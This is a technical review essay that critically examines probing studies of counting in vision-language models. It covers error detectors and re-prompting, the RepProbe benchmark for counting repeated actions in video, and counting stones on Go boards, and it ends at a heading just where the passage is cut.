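An error probe doesn't give the correct count, but it can warn that an answer is probably wrong, so that a system can withhold or recheck it. El-Shangiti and colleagues argue that because their simple probes detect counting errors reliably, VLMs often encode the correct count even when they give a wrong one. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a detector can spot errors without a precise count and can easily score highly when a model is usually wrong.

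### Two ways to build a detector

A detector can compare a true-count probe with a stated-count probe and flag an error if their outputs differ. El-Shangiti and colleagues build one such detector from logistic probes and another from circular ones. They also train a single classifier to predict directly whether the count is wrong. They use an MLP for this because a linear classifier can't in general detect whether two numbers differ. A third, hybrid design trains two circular probes together so that the angle between their outputs predicts an error. The designs come from Sun and colleagues, whose detectors mostly reached 90% to 95% accuracy on sums that the model got wrong half the time.

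For InternVL2-1B, stated-count probes reach an F1 of only about 60% to 65%, yet error detectors on the same hidden states exceed 90%. El-Shangiti and colleagues suggest that the error signal may occupy a more accessible subspace than the stated count. A simpler explanation is that the detector can be right even when the stated-count probe is wrong. Suppose a picture shows seven objects, the model says "five" and the probe outputs four. The probe is wrong about the model's answer, but four still differs from seven, so the detector correctly flags an error.

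Suppose the true-count probe is right 95% of the time and the stated-count probe 62%, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other eight counts. When the model is wrong, the two probes agree by chance only 5% of the time, so the detector catches 95% of errors. It also flags 41% of right answers as wrong. That false-alarm rate is high, but InternVL2-1B gives few right answers. On the pictures with mixed colours and shapes, where 73.5% of its answers are wrong, the detector's F1 for errors would be 0.91.

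A single classifier may have an even easier task. If a model is usually right up to three objects and usually wrong beyond that, the classifier can usually predict whether a count is wrong just by distinguishing few objects from many.

### What an F1 above 90% is worth

Consider a detector that ignores the hidden state and always predicts "wrong". If the model is wrong on a share *p* of the pictures, the detector's precision is *p* and its recall is 1, so its F1 for the error class is

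$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For *p* = 0.735, this is 0.85. The table compares it with a useful detector that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the right answers. The error rates follow from the accuracies that El-Shangiti and colleagues report.

| Model and pictures | Answers wrong | F1 of always predicting "wrong" | F1 of the useful detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B, mixed colours and shapes | 73.5% | 0.85 | 0.93 |
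| InternVL2-4B, mixed colours and shapes | 65.4% | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mixed colours and shapes | 28.5% | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mixed colours and shapes | 20.7% | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mixed colours, one shape | 7.7% | 0.14 | 0.58 |

The useful detector separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in every row, but its F1 falls from 0.93 to 0.58. El-Shangiti and colleagues find near-perfect F1 for the InternVL2 models and lower values for Qwen3-VL, which they attribute to having fewer errors to train on. That may well be part of the reason, but the lower base rate of errors would produce the same pattern on its own.

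All this assumes that they report F1 for the error class, which they don't specify. If they instead average the F1 of both classes, always predicting "wrong" gets only 0.42 in the first row, and a score just above 0.90 is impressive rather than modest. Near-perfect scores would beat that trivial detector either way.

### Asking the model again

El-Shangiti and colleagues re-prompt the model if the detector's score for a picture is at least 0.5. They show it the picture and question again, with its previous answer and the words "That's definitely wrong. The correct count should be:". If the score is lower, they keep the first answer. They compare this with re-prompting for every picture and with re-prompting for the same number of randomly chosen pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four synthetic sets and separately for CountBench.

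| Model | Pictures | First answer | Re-prompt all | Re-prompt at random | Re-prompt flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | synthetic | 26.0 | 26.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| InternVL2-1B | CountBench | 40.2 | 49.2 | 46.8 | 47.0 |
| InternVL2-4B | synthetic | 39.3 | 46.8 | 44.7 | 47.5 |
| InternVL2-4B | CountBench | 51.3 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | synthetic | 68.7 | 69.4 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
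| Qwen3-VL-2B | CountBench | 72.9 | 78.8 | 73.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | synthetic | 82.3 | 87.1 | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | CountBench | 79.9 | 89.0 | 81.1 | 88.6 |

Detector-guided re-prompting gains 5.3 points on average over the 16 combinations of model and synthetic set, compared with 3.4 for re-prompting everything and 1.9 for re-prompting a random selection. Its largest gain is 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B on mixed colours and shapes. But re-prompting everything gains 16.2 points there, so that gain comes more from the second try than from the detector.

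The same is true of the three larger models in general. Re-prompting on every picture comes within a point of using the detector in each of their rows, so the detector mainly saves computation. It saves a lot for Qwen3-VL-8B, which is usually right. The InternVL2 models get 57% to 76% of the pictures in the synthetic sets wrong, so an accurate detector has to flag most of those pictures, not the small subset that El-Shangiti and colleagues describe.

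The strongest evidence for the detector comes from InternVL2-1B on synthetic pictures. On mixed colours and shapes, re-prompting everything lowers accuracy from 26.5% to 23.5%, because the model abandons many right answers when told that they are wrong. Re-prompting only the flagged pictures raises it to 31.8%. A detector that always predicted "wrong" would have the same effect as re-prompting everything, so this detector does separate right answers from wrong ones, whichever F1 the paper uses. But on CountBench, re-prompting the flagged pictures beats re-prompting the random selection by only 0.2 points for this model.

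El-Shangiti and colleagues also tried answer entropy as the trigger, again on InternVL2-1B. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible answers. With a prompt that asks for a careful recount, using entropy raised average accuracy over the four synthetic sets by 0.7 points, though it lowered accuracy on two of them. Using the probe raised the average by 9.2 points. This comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on hundreds of labelled pictures and entropy requires no training. A classifier trained on the model's output scores would be a fairer comparison.

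Detector F1 and accuracy gain have a rank correlation of 0.80 across runs. El-Shangiti and colleagues interpret this as a sign that better error prediction leads to better correction. The base rate of errors could again explain much of the correlation, because more errors make a high F1 easier to reach and also leave more to correct. For example, a model that is right on 92.3% of the pictures can gain at most 7.7 points, however good its detector is.

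### How often a flagged answer becomes right

Most flagged errors stay wrong after the second try. Across the synthetic sets and detectors, the second try corrects 8% to 17% of correctly flagged errors for InternVL2-1B, 4% to 15% for Qwen3-VL-2B and 9% to 28% for InternVL2-4B. Qwen3-VL-8B does better, at 25% to 61%. In the addition study by Sun and colleagues, the best prompts fixed 21 of 178 correctly flagged errors (11.8%).

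The second prompt also gives the model a strong hint that its first answer is wrong. If that answer is ruled out, eight counts remain, and a random guess among them is right 12.5% of the time. The two smallest models do no better than that in most cases, though they may also repeat the old answer, which a guesser who took the hint would not do. For these models, the corrections are therefore little evidence that the right count was available and only needed prompting.

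The low correction rates also don't show that the count was missing. The second try sends the picture through the same layers, so if the output layer fails to use the count the first time, it may well fail again. The rates do show that re-prompting brings out little of the decodable information. On the synthetic sets, El-Shangiti and colleagues report an F1 above 80% for every type of true-count probe except the regression, while InternVL2-1B reaches only 33% accuracy after correction. Replacing each flagged answer with the probe's own count would probably work far better, but a classifier trained on labelled counts would then be doing the counting. If "the model knows the count" means that the model can use it when told to try again, these results partly support the claim for Qwen3-VL-8B and barely support it for the smaller models.

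The correction rates can also be used to estimate roughly how many errors a detector catches. When re-prompting turns no right answers into wrong ones, the gain in accuracy equals the share of pictures correctly flagged times the correction rate. For Qwen3-VL-8B on mixed colours and one shape, the detector built from logistic probes gains 2.56 points at a correction rate of 61%, so it correctly flags about 4.2% of the pictures, or ten of the 18 errors. The same calculation for InternVL2-1B on pictures with one colour and one shape gives about 174 of 179. Both estimates are approximate because the published rates are averages over three seeds. The detector therefore misses nearly half the errors of Qwen3-VL-8B, the model with few errors, where an error detector would be most useful.

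### Does the detector read errors or crowded pictures?

El-Shangiti and colleagues also trained detectors on the vision encoder. These got high F1 scores too, but they think these detectors probably classify scene complexity. The VLMs make more errors on pictures with many objects, and the encoder represents such pictures differently, so a detector can learn to predict "error" for crowded pictures and "correct" for sparse ones.

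The same objection applies to the detectors in the language model, although El-Shangiti and colleagues raise it only for the encoder. The true count is decodable at the last text token, so anything determined by the count is easy to predict there. The coloured area also grows with the count, because objects in the synthetic pictures have a fixed size.

Comparing two count probes has the same problem. Suppose a model usually says "six" when it sees eight objects. The stated-count probe can learn to output six whenever the hidden state indicates eight. It then disagrees with the true-count probe on every picture of eight objects, including those for which the model says "eight".

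A detector that receives only the true count and no hidden state would be a useful baseline, and it could score well. Suppose a model is always right up to five objects and wrong on 10% of pictures with six, 30% with seven, 60% with eight and 90% with nine. If counts from one to nine are equally common, the model is wrong on 21% of the pictures. A rule that flags every picture of eight or nine objects catches 79% of the errors, 75% of its flags are correct, and its F1 is 0.77. The useful detector in the earlier table got 0.79 at almost the same error rate. El-Shangiti and colleagues report no such baseline for their models, so it is unclear how much their detectors improve on it.

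Work on text models shows why the baseline matters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a hidden-state probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it outperforms a classifier based on features of the prompt, such as its length, topic and keywords. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a rule based on length alone beat both probes in all 20 runs of one evaluation. Hidden states can still improve predictions when added to a baseline. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), the task is to predict whether a text model will answer correctly. Hidden states alone reach an AUC of 0.683 and a baseline of output probabilities and question features reaches 0.681, but adding the hidden states to that baseline raises its AUC by about 0.05.

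A stricter test holds the difficulty fixed. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), whose linear error probe reaches an AUC of about 0.95 on text problems, includes a control of this kind within single problems. An equivalent test for counting is simple because a program can draw hundreds of pictures with exactly seven circles in different positions. If a detector still ranks the miscounted pictures above the others, it must use something other than the number of objects. That could be a visual feature that makes some arrangements harder to count, such as nearly touching circles, so this test wouldn't show that the detector compares the true count with the stated one.

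### Hallucinations and new data

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to VLM errors of all kinds. They tried to predict hallucinations, meaning answers that contradict the picture or the known right answer, before the model produces any tokens. They collected 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, had GPT-4 label the answers of eight VLMs, and trained MLP probes on hidden states. At the last text token of the final layer, the probes reached an AUC between 0.90 and 0.94 for seven of the models and 0.61 for the eighth, FastVLM-7B.

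Errors are rare here, which makes high precision harder to reach. Gemma3-12B has the highest AUC at that position, 0.935, and hallucinates on about 11% of the questions. At the threshold with the best F1, its probe catches 71% of the hallucinations, and 57% of its flags are correct. In 1,000 questions with about 108 hallucinations, it would flag around 134 answers, 77 of them correctly. Its F1 is only 0.63, but always predicting "wrong" would get 0.20. The probe therefore improves on that baseline far more than a counting detector with an F1 of 0.91 improves on the same baseline for InternVL2-1B, if that F1 is for the error class.

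Mixing benchmarks raises the problem of difficulty again. Averaged over the models, hallucinations occur in 47% of answers about video and time but only 7% of those about attributes such as colour. A probe that only recognised the type of question would therefore score above chance on the pooled AUC. The AUC is still 0.86 within the attribute questions, so question type can't fully explain the probe's performance. But it falls to 0.69 for questions about knowledge and identity, and to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for the small group about video and time. For three of the models, the probe already reaches 0.86 at the earliest language-model layer tested, before the model has done much processing of the picture and question together. I expect a classifier that sees only the question would do fairly well on these three.

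## Counting repeated actions in video

To count push-ups in a video, a model has to tell one from the next and keep a running total across frames, whereas a picture shows all its objects at once. Clip length also becomes a correlate of the count, because clips with more repetitions usually last longer. *RepProbe*, a benchmark by Mahsa Khoshnoodi and Sarah Adel Bargal, tests whether VLMs that miscount repeated actions still hold the right count in the state from which they start their answer.

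### Clips with a known number of repetitions

The real clips come from RepCount, a collection of exercise videos in which annotators marked the start and end of each repetition. Khoshnoodi and Bargal cut out runs of one to 20 complete repetitions, taken from the start, middle and end of a video if it was long enough. This gave 32,233 clips from 1,038 videos. Few videos contain many repetitions, so low counts are more common. Most of the probing therefore uses a subset of 10,000 clips, with 500 for each count.

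Another 10,000 clips are synthetic. Each lasts four seconds and shows simple shapes with one property that goes through one to 20 complete cycles. The clips fall into ten families, such as a disc flashing, a pendulum swinging or a shape changing colour.

The researchers asked seven openly available VLMs for the number of repetitions and also ran two specialist counters. The table gives the percentage of answers on all the real clips that were within one of the true count.

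| Model | 1–6 repetitions | 7–13 | 14–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCounts (specialist) | 87.5 | 71.0 | 65.6 |
| RepNet (specialist) | 79.1 | 36.4 | 21.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 62.1 | 43.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Five other VLMs | 2.1–33.1 | 9.3–33.0 | 2.2–7.3 |

Every VLM does badly at high counts. ESCounts does not, but RepNet does no better there than NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2. ESCounts may have an unfair advantage. Sinha, Stergiou and Damen, who introduced it in *Every Shot Counts* (2024), trained it on 758 of the 1,041 videos in RepCount's public part, so its training data probably includes many of the videos that RepProbe's clips come from. It also takes every fourth frame, while most of the VLMs get 16 frames per clip, regardless of length. Cosmos-Reason2 gets four frames per second, a median of 57 per real clip.

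Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your VLM is not good at counting pushups* that detecting *N* repetitions takes at least 2*N* frames, so 16 frames are enough for at most eight repetitions. Khoshnoodi and Bargal therefore ran a separate test with a fixed number of frames per repetition. At 20 repetitions, going from one frame per repetition to eight cut Cosmos-Reason2's mean error from 14.0 to 4.6. But even with eight frames per repetition, the error grew between five and 20 repetitions, from 2.5 to 4.6 for Cosmos-Reason2 and from 2.9 to 7.9 for Qwen3-VL. Khoshnoodi and Bargal conclude that sparse sampling alone doesn't explain the collapse. That is true of the absolute error, but the error as a percentage of the true count fell over the same range, from 49% to 23% for Cosmos-Reason2 and from 59% to 39% for Qwen3-VL. With enough frames, the remaining error looks more like ordinary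 imprecision than a collapse.

Two other studies suggest that models lose information about repetitions well before they produce an answer. Video files store the movement between frames to save space. *Counting Beyond Frames* (Li, Ding and Li, 2026) used this record to score candidate counts, then used the scores to adjust a model's answer probabilities. Accuracy on the MotionBench benchmark rose from 23.0% to 57.5% without retraining. *The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash could list the time of each event in simple synthetic videos. In videos with at least five events at 2.5 per second or faster, the model listed 18.1% of the events and got 0.2% of the counts right. It received about one frame per second, so most events fell between frames.

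When Baskar and colleagues gave the model frames from around each event in their bouncing-ball videos, counting accuracy was nearly perfect up to five events, fell to 66% at six and was close to zero at ten or more. Failure to find the events therefore explains only part of the difficulty. But a list of event times is an output, like a count, so it can't show what the model's hidden states contain.

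### One hidden state, two linear maps

Khoshnoodi and Bargal probed the two best VLMs, Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. According to the Cosmos-Reason2-8B model card, NVIDIA made that model by further training Qwen3-VL-8B, keeping the same architecture. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models.

The probe is a 20-class multinomial logistic classifier that takes as input the state at the last prompt token after the final layer. It is trained on 1,000 clips, and for the real clips the training and test sets come from different source videos. The output layer uses the same state, after normalisation, to choose the first token of the answer. Both maps are linear, so the probe has no more capacity than the output layer. Khoshnoodi and Bargal argue that the output layer therefore had access to any count the probe recovers, so the failure must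 lie in the output. *Temporal Reasoning Transfer from Text to Video* (2024) had already traced video models' trouble with time mainly to the language model, and this argument narrows the source to the model's last step.

The table gives mean absolute errors on the balanced real clips and the synthetic clips. The last two rows are baselines, each calculated by giving the same answer for every clip.

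| Clips | Source of the count | 1–6 | 7–13 | 14–20 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Cosmos-Reason2 answer | 1.91 | 3.20 | 6.35 | 3.91 |
| Real | Cosmos-Reason2 probe | 1.62 | 2.99 | 2.75 | 2.49 |
| Real | Qwen3-VL answer | 2.45 | 6.97 | 13.43 | 7.88 |
| Real | Qwen3-VL probe | 2.27 | 3.23 | 3.54 | 3.05 |
| Synthetic | Cosmos-Reason2 answer | 1.51 | 6.90 | 13.95 | 7.75 |
| Synthetic | Cosmos-Reason2 probe | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
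| Synthetic | Qwen3-VL answer | 1.50 | 6.99 | 13.91 | 7.77 |
| Synthetic | Qwen3-VL probe | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Either | always 10 | 6.5 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Either | always 3 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The probe's advantage on real clips comes mostly from clips with many repetitions. For clips with up to six repetitions, Qwen3-VL's answers and its probe's predictions are within one of the true count equally often (58.9%). For clips with seven to 13 repetitions, Cosmos-Reason2's answers are within one of the true count slightly more often than its probe's predictions (40.7% vs. 39.7%).

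If the probe can read the count from the shared state, then the count wasn't lost in an earlier layer, and finding it didn't take a complicated computation. But even with equal capacity, the training differs, because only the probe is trained on this task alone.

"The output" is also ambiguous, because the output layer may read the wrong directions, or earlier layers may have failed to write the count along the directions it reads. Garcia's text model still failed in free generation after its digit rows were retrained, because other tokens outscored the digits. When Garcia restricted it to digits, it got 59% right. Adjusting the attention weights in the layers before the output gave 83% in free generation, averaged over several tasks. So a count can be decodable from the final state even when the repair that works best is in earlier layers.

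Two-digit numbers limit the argument further. These models write numbers digit by digit and, as Li, Ding and Li note, commit to the first digit before the others exist. For a clip with 17 repetitions, the output layer only has to choose "1" from the state that the probe reads, and the "7" comes from a later state. If the model answers "5", the error occurs at the probed state, but if it answers "12", the first digit is right and the error comes from a state that RepProbe doesn't probe. Eleven of the 20 counts (1 and 10 to 19) start with "1", so a probe for the first digit alone would more closely match what the output layer does at that position.

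### What a mean error of 2.5 is worth

As a control, Khoshnoodi and Bargal trained a Cosmos-Reason2 probe on shuffled labels. Its mean error was 6.57, about the same as random guessing, since two random numbers from one to 20 differ by 6.65 on average. Always guessing 10 is a stricter baseline, with an error of 5.0. Both probes have much lower errors than that, but Qwen3-VL's own answers have a higher error of 7.88.

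Choosing 10 requires knowing the range of possible counts. The probe gets this range from its 20 classes and labelled training examples, but nobody tells the model that the count is at most 20. In the test with a fixed number of frames per repetition, one of Qwen3-VL's mean errors at 20 repetitions is 21.4. A mean error that large requires some answers above 40, whereas the probe can't answer above 20.

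Someone who knew only whether a clip has more than ten repetitions could match the Cosmos-Reason2 probe's mean error of 2.5 by guessing 15 if it does and 5 if it doesn't. The probe recovers more information than this, since it is within one of the true count on 50% of the clips, compared with 30% for those guesses. It gets the exact count on about 25%, and the Qwen3-VL probe on about 22%, compared with 13% and 9% for the models' answers. The probes can therefore get a better estimate from the final state than the models give, but usually not the exact count.

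The range can't explain the whole difference. After adjusting for clip length, the true count has a correlation of 0.71 with the probe's predictions for Cosmos-Reason2, but only 0.33 with the model's own answers. Using the wrong scale, for instance by halving every count, wouldn't lower this correlation, although a few wild answers could. A fairer comparison would state the range in the prompt, or use the 1,000 training clips to learn which true count usually goes with each answer.

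### A few favoured numbers

Khoshnoodi and Bargal find that the models' answers cluster around a few numbers, largely regardless of the video. On real clips, 10 makes up 13.7% of answers and 12 makes up 7.6%, whereas each true count makes up 5% of the balanced set. They take this as further evidence that the failure lies in the output.

They considered whether the digits themselves cause the pattern, since one-digit answers need fewer tokens. To avoid this difference, they compared the output layer's scores for the words "one" to "twenty", each of which is a single token. The scores again favoured one word across the range of counts, "fifteen" for Qwen3-VL and "eighteen" for Cosmos-Reason2. But the prompt asks for an integer, so scores for words may be weak evidence of how the models choose digits. The favoured numbers also differ between the two methods.

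The reported correlation between how often the models give a number and how common its word is in text is 0.41. With only 20 numbers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.72, so the correlation may be due to chance.

The tens may also come from exercise videos, since people often exercise in sets of ten. Li, Chen and colleagues found that ten was the most common count both in their training data and in their 446 test clips. One small Qwen3-VL model answered about 10 whatever the video showed. Always answering 10 would be right on 9.9% of those clips, more often than Qwen3-VL-8B (7.2%). Li, Chen and colleagues therefore also report *R*², the share of variation in the true counts that the answers explain. It is zero for a model that always gives the average count and negative for one that does worse. The small model scored −0.34. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.82 and gave the exact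 count on 42.1% of the clips, so not every VLM gives nearly the same answer every time.

On synthetic clips, both models' errors almost exactly match those from always answering "three" (last row of the error table). The favoured number therefore seems to change with the type of video, which is hard to explain by a fixed bias in the output layer.

A model that favours one number may represent the correct count internally but be unable to express it, or it may never have detected the repetitions. If a fixed bias hides the count, subtracting each number's average score over many clips from its score on a given clip should reveal it, much as moving the threshold can for yes-no answers.

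### Clip length, position and type of exercise

Clip length correlates with the count at 0.55 in the balanced real set, and the models have easy access to it. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the model receives a written timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of video features. Cosmos-Reason2 also receives more frames for longer clips.

Khoshnoodi and Bargal tested whether clip length could explain the Cosmos-Reason2 probe's success by fitting a predictor that used only length. Its error, divided by the true count, averaged 0.57, against 0.30 for the probe. Among clips whose lengths differed by at most two seconds, the probe's mean error was 2.87, compared with 4.59 for the model's answers. Clip position matters even less, since a linear probe correctly identified whether a clip came from the start, middle or end of its video only 38.7% of the time, where chance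 is 33.3%.

These tests rule out length alone and position alone as explanations, but not length combined with the type of exercise. A 20-second clip might contain seven slow squats or 20 jumping jacks. A probe that picks up both the length and the exercise can estimate the count from the exercise's usual pace, without any information about the individual repetitions. Using new source videos doesn't prevent this if they show the same exercises, and neither does comparing clips of similar length. A baseline given only the clip length and the exercise name would test this directly.

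The researchers also point out that the correlation between length and count falls to 0.12 among clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, but any correlation tends to shrink when one variable covers a narrower range. Length can still help to tell 17 repetitions from five, and large differences like that affect the mean error most.

The results by layer make this concern more serious. For Cosmos-Reason2, a probe on the state after the first of 36 layers has a mean error of 2.91, compared with 2.49 after the last. Always guessing 10 gives an error of 5.0, so the probe achieves about 83% of its final improvement over that baseline after one layer. By then, the last prompt token has attended to the video only once, so its state is unlikely to contain a full count unless the vision encoder had already done most of the counting. Length and type of exercise would be much easier to pick up.

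For Qwen3-VL, the error falls from 4.09 after the first layer to 3.05 after the last, so only about 47% of the improvement is present after the first layer. Qwen3-VL always receives 16 frames, while Cosmos-Reason2 receives more frames for longer clips. The Cosmos-Reason2 probe may therefore succeed early partly because of the number of frames, although the model's extra training could also explain the difference.

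### Speed and unseen families in the synthetic clips

The synthetic clips are the strongest evidence in RepProbe for a gap between internal and expressed information. They all last four seconds and show no exercise, so the count can't be inferred from clip length or an exercise's usual pace. The probes are still within one of the true count on 91% to 93% of the clips, compared with 16% to 18% for the models' answers. Whatever information the probes use, the final states differ between clips that get much the same answer from the models.

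But fixing the clip length makes the count exactly proportional to speed. In four-second clips, 20 cycles always run four times as fast as five. A probe could then predict the count from how quickly the picture changes, even if the model keeps no running total. Clips that vary in both length and speed would separate count from speed.

Both models receive 16 frames per synthetic clip, about a quarter of a second apart, which is too few to follow more than eight cycles. If the frames are exactly evenly spaced, a movement with 17 cycles advances by one and one-sixteenth cycles between frames, so its frames look the same as those of a movement with a single cycle. Yet the probes do about as well from 14 to 20 cycles as from one to six, so they must use some other cue. Slightly uneven frame times could provide one. The drawing program could also provide one. If every flash lasted equally long,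 for example, the disc would be visible in more frames when there were more flashes.

The synthetic results also don't show that the models represent number the same way for different kinds of change. RepProbe reports no test on families that the probe hasn't seen. If the families are equally common, each combination of family and count has about 50 clips, of which about five appear in a training set of 1,000. The probe could therefore learn separately what 12 flashes and 12 swings look like. Training it on nine families and testing it on the tenth would show how well what it learned applies to a new family.

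## Counting stones on Go boards beyond the training range

A probe gives stronger evidence when it works on inputs outside the range of its training data. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, ran such a test with pictures of Go boards. They trained a small VLM from scratch, so they know which numbers appeared in its training images and which appeared only in text. The training images for both the model and the probe contain at most 49 black stones, while the test images contain up to 120.

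Pang and colleagues conclude that the model internally represents every stone and, to some degree, how many there are, but can't output the count. The evidence that it represents every stone is good. The rest is less certain, because their probe detects only single stones and the researchers add up the detections themselves.

### Different ranges for pictures and text

The model has a vision encoder and a language decoder of two layers each, with hidden states of only 32 numbers. Each board has 19 × 19 = 361 points, with black and white stones placed at random. The numbers of black and white stones differ by at most 30, so the total area covered by stones is only a rough guide to the black count. Each stone is 14 pixels wide, the same width as a patch, so every point on the board has its own visual token.

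The decoder first learned to count a given letter in strings of 361 characters, with up to 99 occurrences. The whole model then learned to count black stones on boards with up to 49 of them. Text training continued during this phase so that the model wouldn't forget the larger numbers.

The model can therefore correctly answer "75" for a string, but it has never had to give that answer for a picture. If it fails on a board with 75 stones, three explanations remain. The encoder may not keep the stones apart on a crowded board (a failure of what Pang and colleagues call visual individuation). The decoder may lose track of the quantity (magnitude awareness), or it may represent the quantity but fail to connect it to the right digits (symbolic mapping).

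The model counts letters with 100% accuracy up to 99 and stones with 100% accuracy up to 49. Its accuracy on stones falls to 0% from 50 onwards. It also fails on letters above 99, so it hasn't learned a general rule for counting either one.

### The hidden number and the two gaps

To find out whether the encoder still separates the stones, Pang and colleagues trained a binary linear probe on its output. For each visual token *z*ᵢ, the probe outputs 1 if there is a black stone at that point and 0 if not. The sum of these marks is the *hidden number*:

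$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{361} f_{\text{probe}}(z_i)$$

They compare it with the true count *N*(G) and the model's stated count *N*(P):

$$\text{vision gap} = |N_H - N_G|, \qquad \text{language gap} = |N_H - N_P|$$

The table works through some possible results for a board with 75 black stones.

| Tokens marked as black | Model's answer | Vision gap | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 49 | 0 | 26 |
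| 75 | 5 | 0 | 70 |
| 72 | 49 | 3 | 23 |
| 72 | 72 | 3 | 0 |

The observed vision gap stays close to zero up to 120 stones, while the language gap jumps at 50. The first two rows therefore apply to the small model. But when the vision gap is zero, the hidden number equals the true count, so the language gap is the model's total error. The gap places the error somewhere after the encoder but doesn't show what goes wrong there.

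Mistakes can also cancel out in a sum. If the probe misses two stones and marks two empty points as black, the vision gap is still zero. Accuracy on individual tokens would be a stricter measure.

### Adding up the marks outside the model

The probe's task stays the same above 49, which makes its success there less surprising. A black patch looks the same on a board with 30 stones as on one with 120, and the probe never has to output anything larger than one. If an encoder passed on its patches unchanged, the hidden number would still be right for every board, although the encoder would have counted nothing. A vision gap of zero therefore shows that the stones are individually detectable, not that any hidden state holds their total. By contrast, El-Shangiti and colleagues train probes to predict the total from a single vector.

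A probe on the raw patches would be a useful baseline and would probably do very well here. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of earlier work on simple synthetic pictures, where they say a linear probe can exceed 99% counting accuracy before the VLM has processed the input. Still, the probe results rule out the possibility that the encoder's attention layers, which mix information between patches, blurred the stones together on these unusually crowded boards.

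Stones are especially easy to separate when they are aligned with patches. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count*, Che, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer to count black disks and varied only the disks' positions. The model first reached 100% accuracy for every count after one epoch with disks at patch centres, nine epochs with random placement, and 14 with disks split across patch edges. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion and varied objects may cause perceptual errors that don't occur with their boards.

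Even when every stone is clear, adding them up inside the model is a separate step that can fail. Attention computes weighted averages, so a position that attends to the board receives the *share* of attention that falls on the stones. Che, Quan and colleagues work this out for one attention head, *M* visual tokens and *n* objects, each of which gets *r* times the weight of a background token:

$$A(n) = \frac{nr}{M + n(r-1)}$$

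Each object raises the share by the same amount if *r* is 1, but by less than the previous object if *r* is larger. With *M* = 361 and *r* = 10, the first stone raises the share by 0.027 and the 76th by 0.0033, about an eighth as much. Neighbouring totals therefore become harder to tell apart as the board fills up.

*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal et al., 2026) proves a related result for a single attention layer without normalisation. With standard softmax attention, a linear regression can't recover every count exactly. Rounding solves this, but the model's weights must then grow with the maximum input length. A classifier avoids the large weights but needs a separate output vector for each count, which it would normally have to learn from examples of that count.

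### Comparing stones with letters

Pang and colleagues tested the sense of quantity with a task that doesn't require a numerical answer. The model receives a board and a string and must output "True" if the board has as many black stones as the string has target letters, and "False" otherwise. Half the pairs match, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Training for this task again used boards with at most 49 stones.

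The model stays above 70% accuracy on boards with 50 to 99 stones, although it starts to decline in the middle of that range. Above 99 it is no better than guessing. (The paper's introduction gives matching 110 stones with 110 letters as an example of success, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

This is the study's best evidence that the model itself combines the stones into some kind of quantity, since no single stone determines the answer. But reaching 70% accuracy doesn't require a precise quantity. Suppose the two counts in each non-matching pair are random numbers from 50 to 99, and a model answers "True" whenever they differ by 15 or less. It would get all the matching pairs right and 49% of the others, or 74% overall. A sense of quantity accurate only to within about 15 stones could therefore be enough, depending on how far apart the non-matching counts are.

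The model may also be able to compare the number of stones with the number of letters without representing either number. If each stone moves a hidden state in one direction and each letter moves it back, the state returns to its starting point when the amounts match, without anything in it representing 75.

### Hiding stones from the decoder

To test whether the model uses the information the probe detects, Pang and colleagues hid the tokens of *k* black stones from the model's attention. They used boards with up to 49 stones, which the model always counts correctly. If the model's answer depends on these tokens, hiding three of 40 stones should change it to 37.

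Hiding *k* stones lowered the answer by exactly *k* in nearly every case for up to three stones, and slightly less often for four. For five, the paper gives two different success rates, 77.2% and 73.25%, and both are too low to support the main text's claim that the drop is deterministic up to five. Pang and colleagues suggest that hiding so many tokens shifts the distribution of attention.

The single-head model of Che, Quan and colleagues makes that suggestion more concrete. Hiding a stone's token isn't the same as replacing the stone with an empty point, because it leaves fewer tokens to share the attention. If the decoder judges the count from the stones' share of attention, a board with *N* stones and *k* of them hidden should look like an ordinary board with this many stones, whatever the value of *r*:

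$$N' = \frac{361\,(N-k)}{361-k}$$

For 49 stones with five hidden, *N*′ is 44.6, which rounds to 45 instead of the correct 44. Rounding always gives the right answer with up to three hidden stones. With four hidden, it fails only on boards with 49 stones, and with five, it fails on boards with 41 or more. If all counts are equally common, the expected success rates are 98% for four hidden stones and 80% for five, which is fairly close to what Pang and colleagues observed.

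This agreement doesn't prove that the decoder works this way, but it fits a model that represents the count as a proportion of the board. That would be a kind of internal total, which the hidden number can't show. But the evidence covers only boards the model counts correctly. The test would be more informative about the failures if it also measured whether hiding stones changes the answer on a board of 75. The test also removes all the information in a token, so it doesn't show that the decoder uses the particular direction the probe found.

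### Probes inside the decoder

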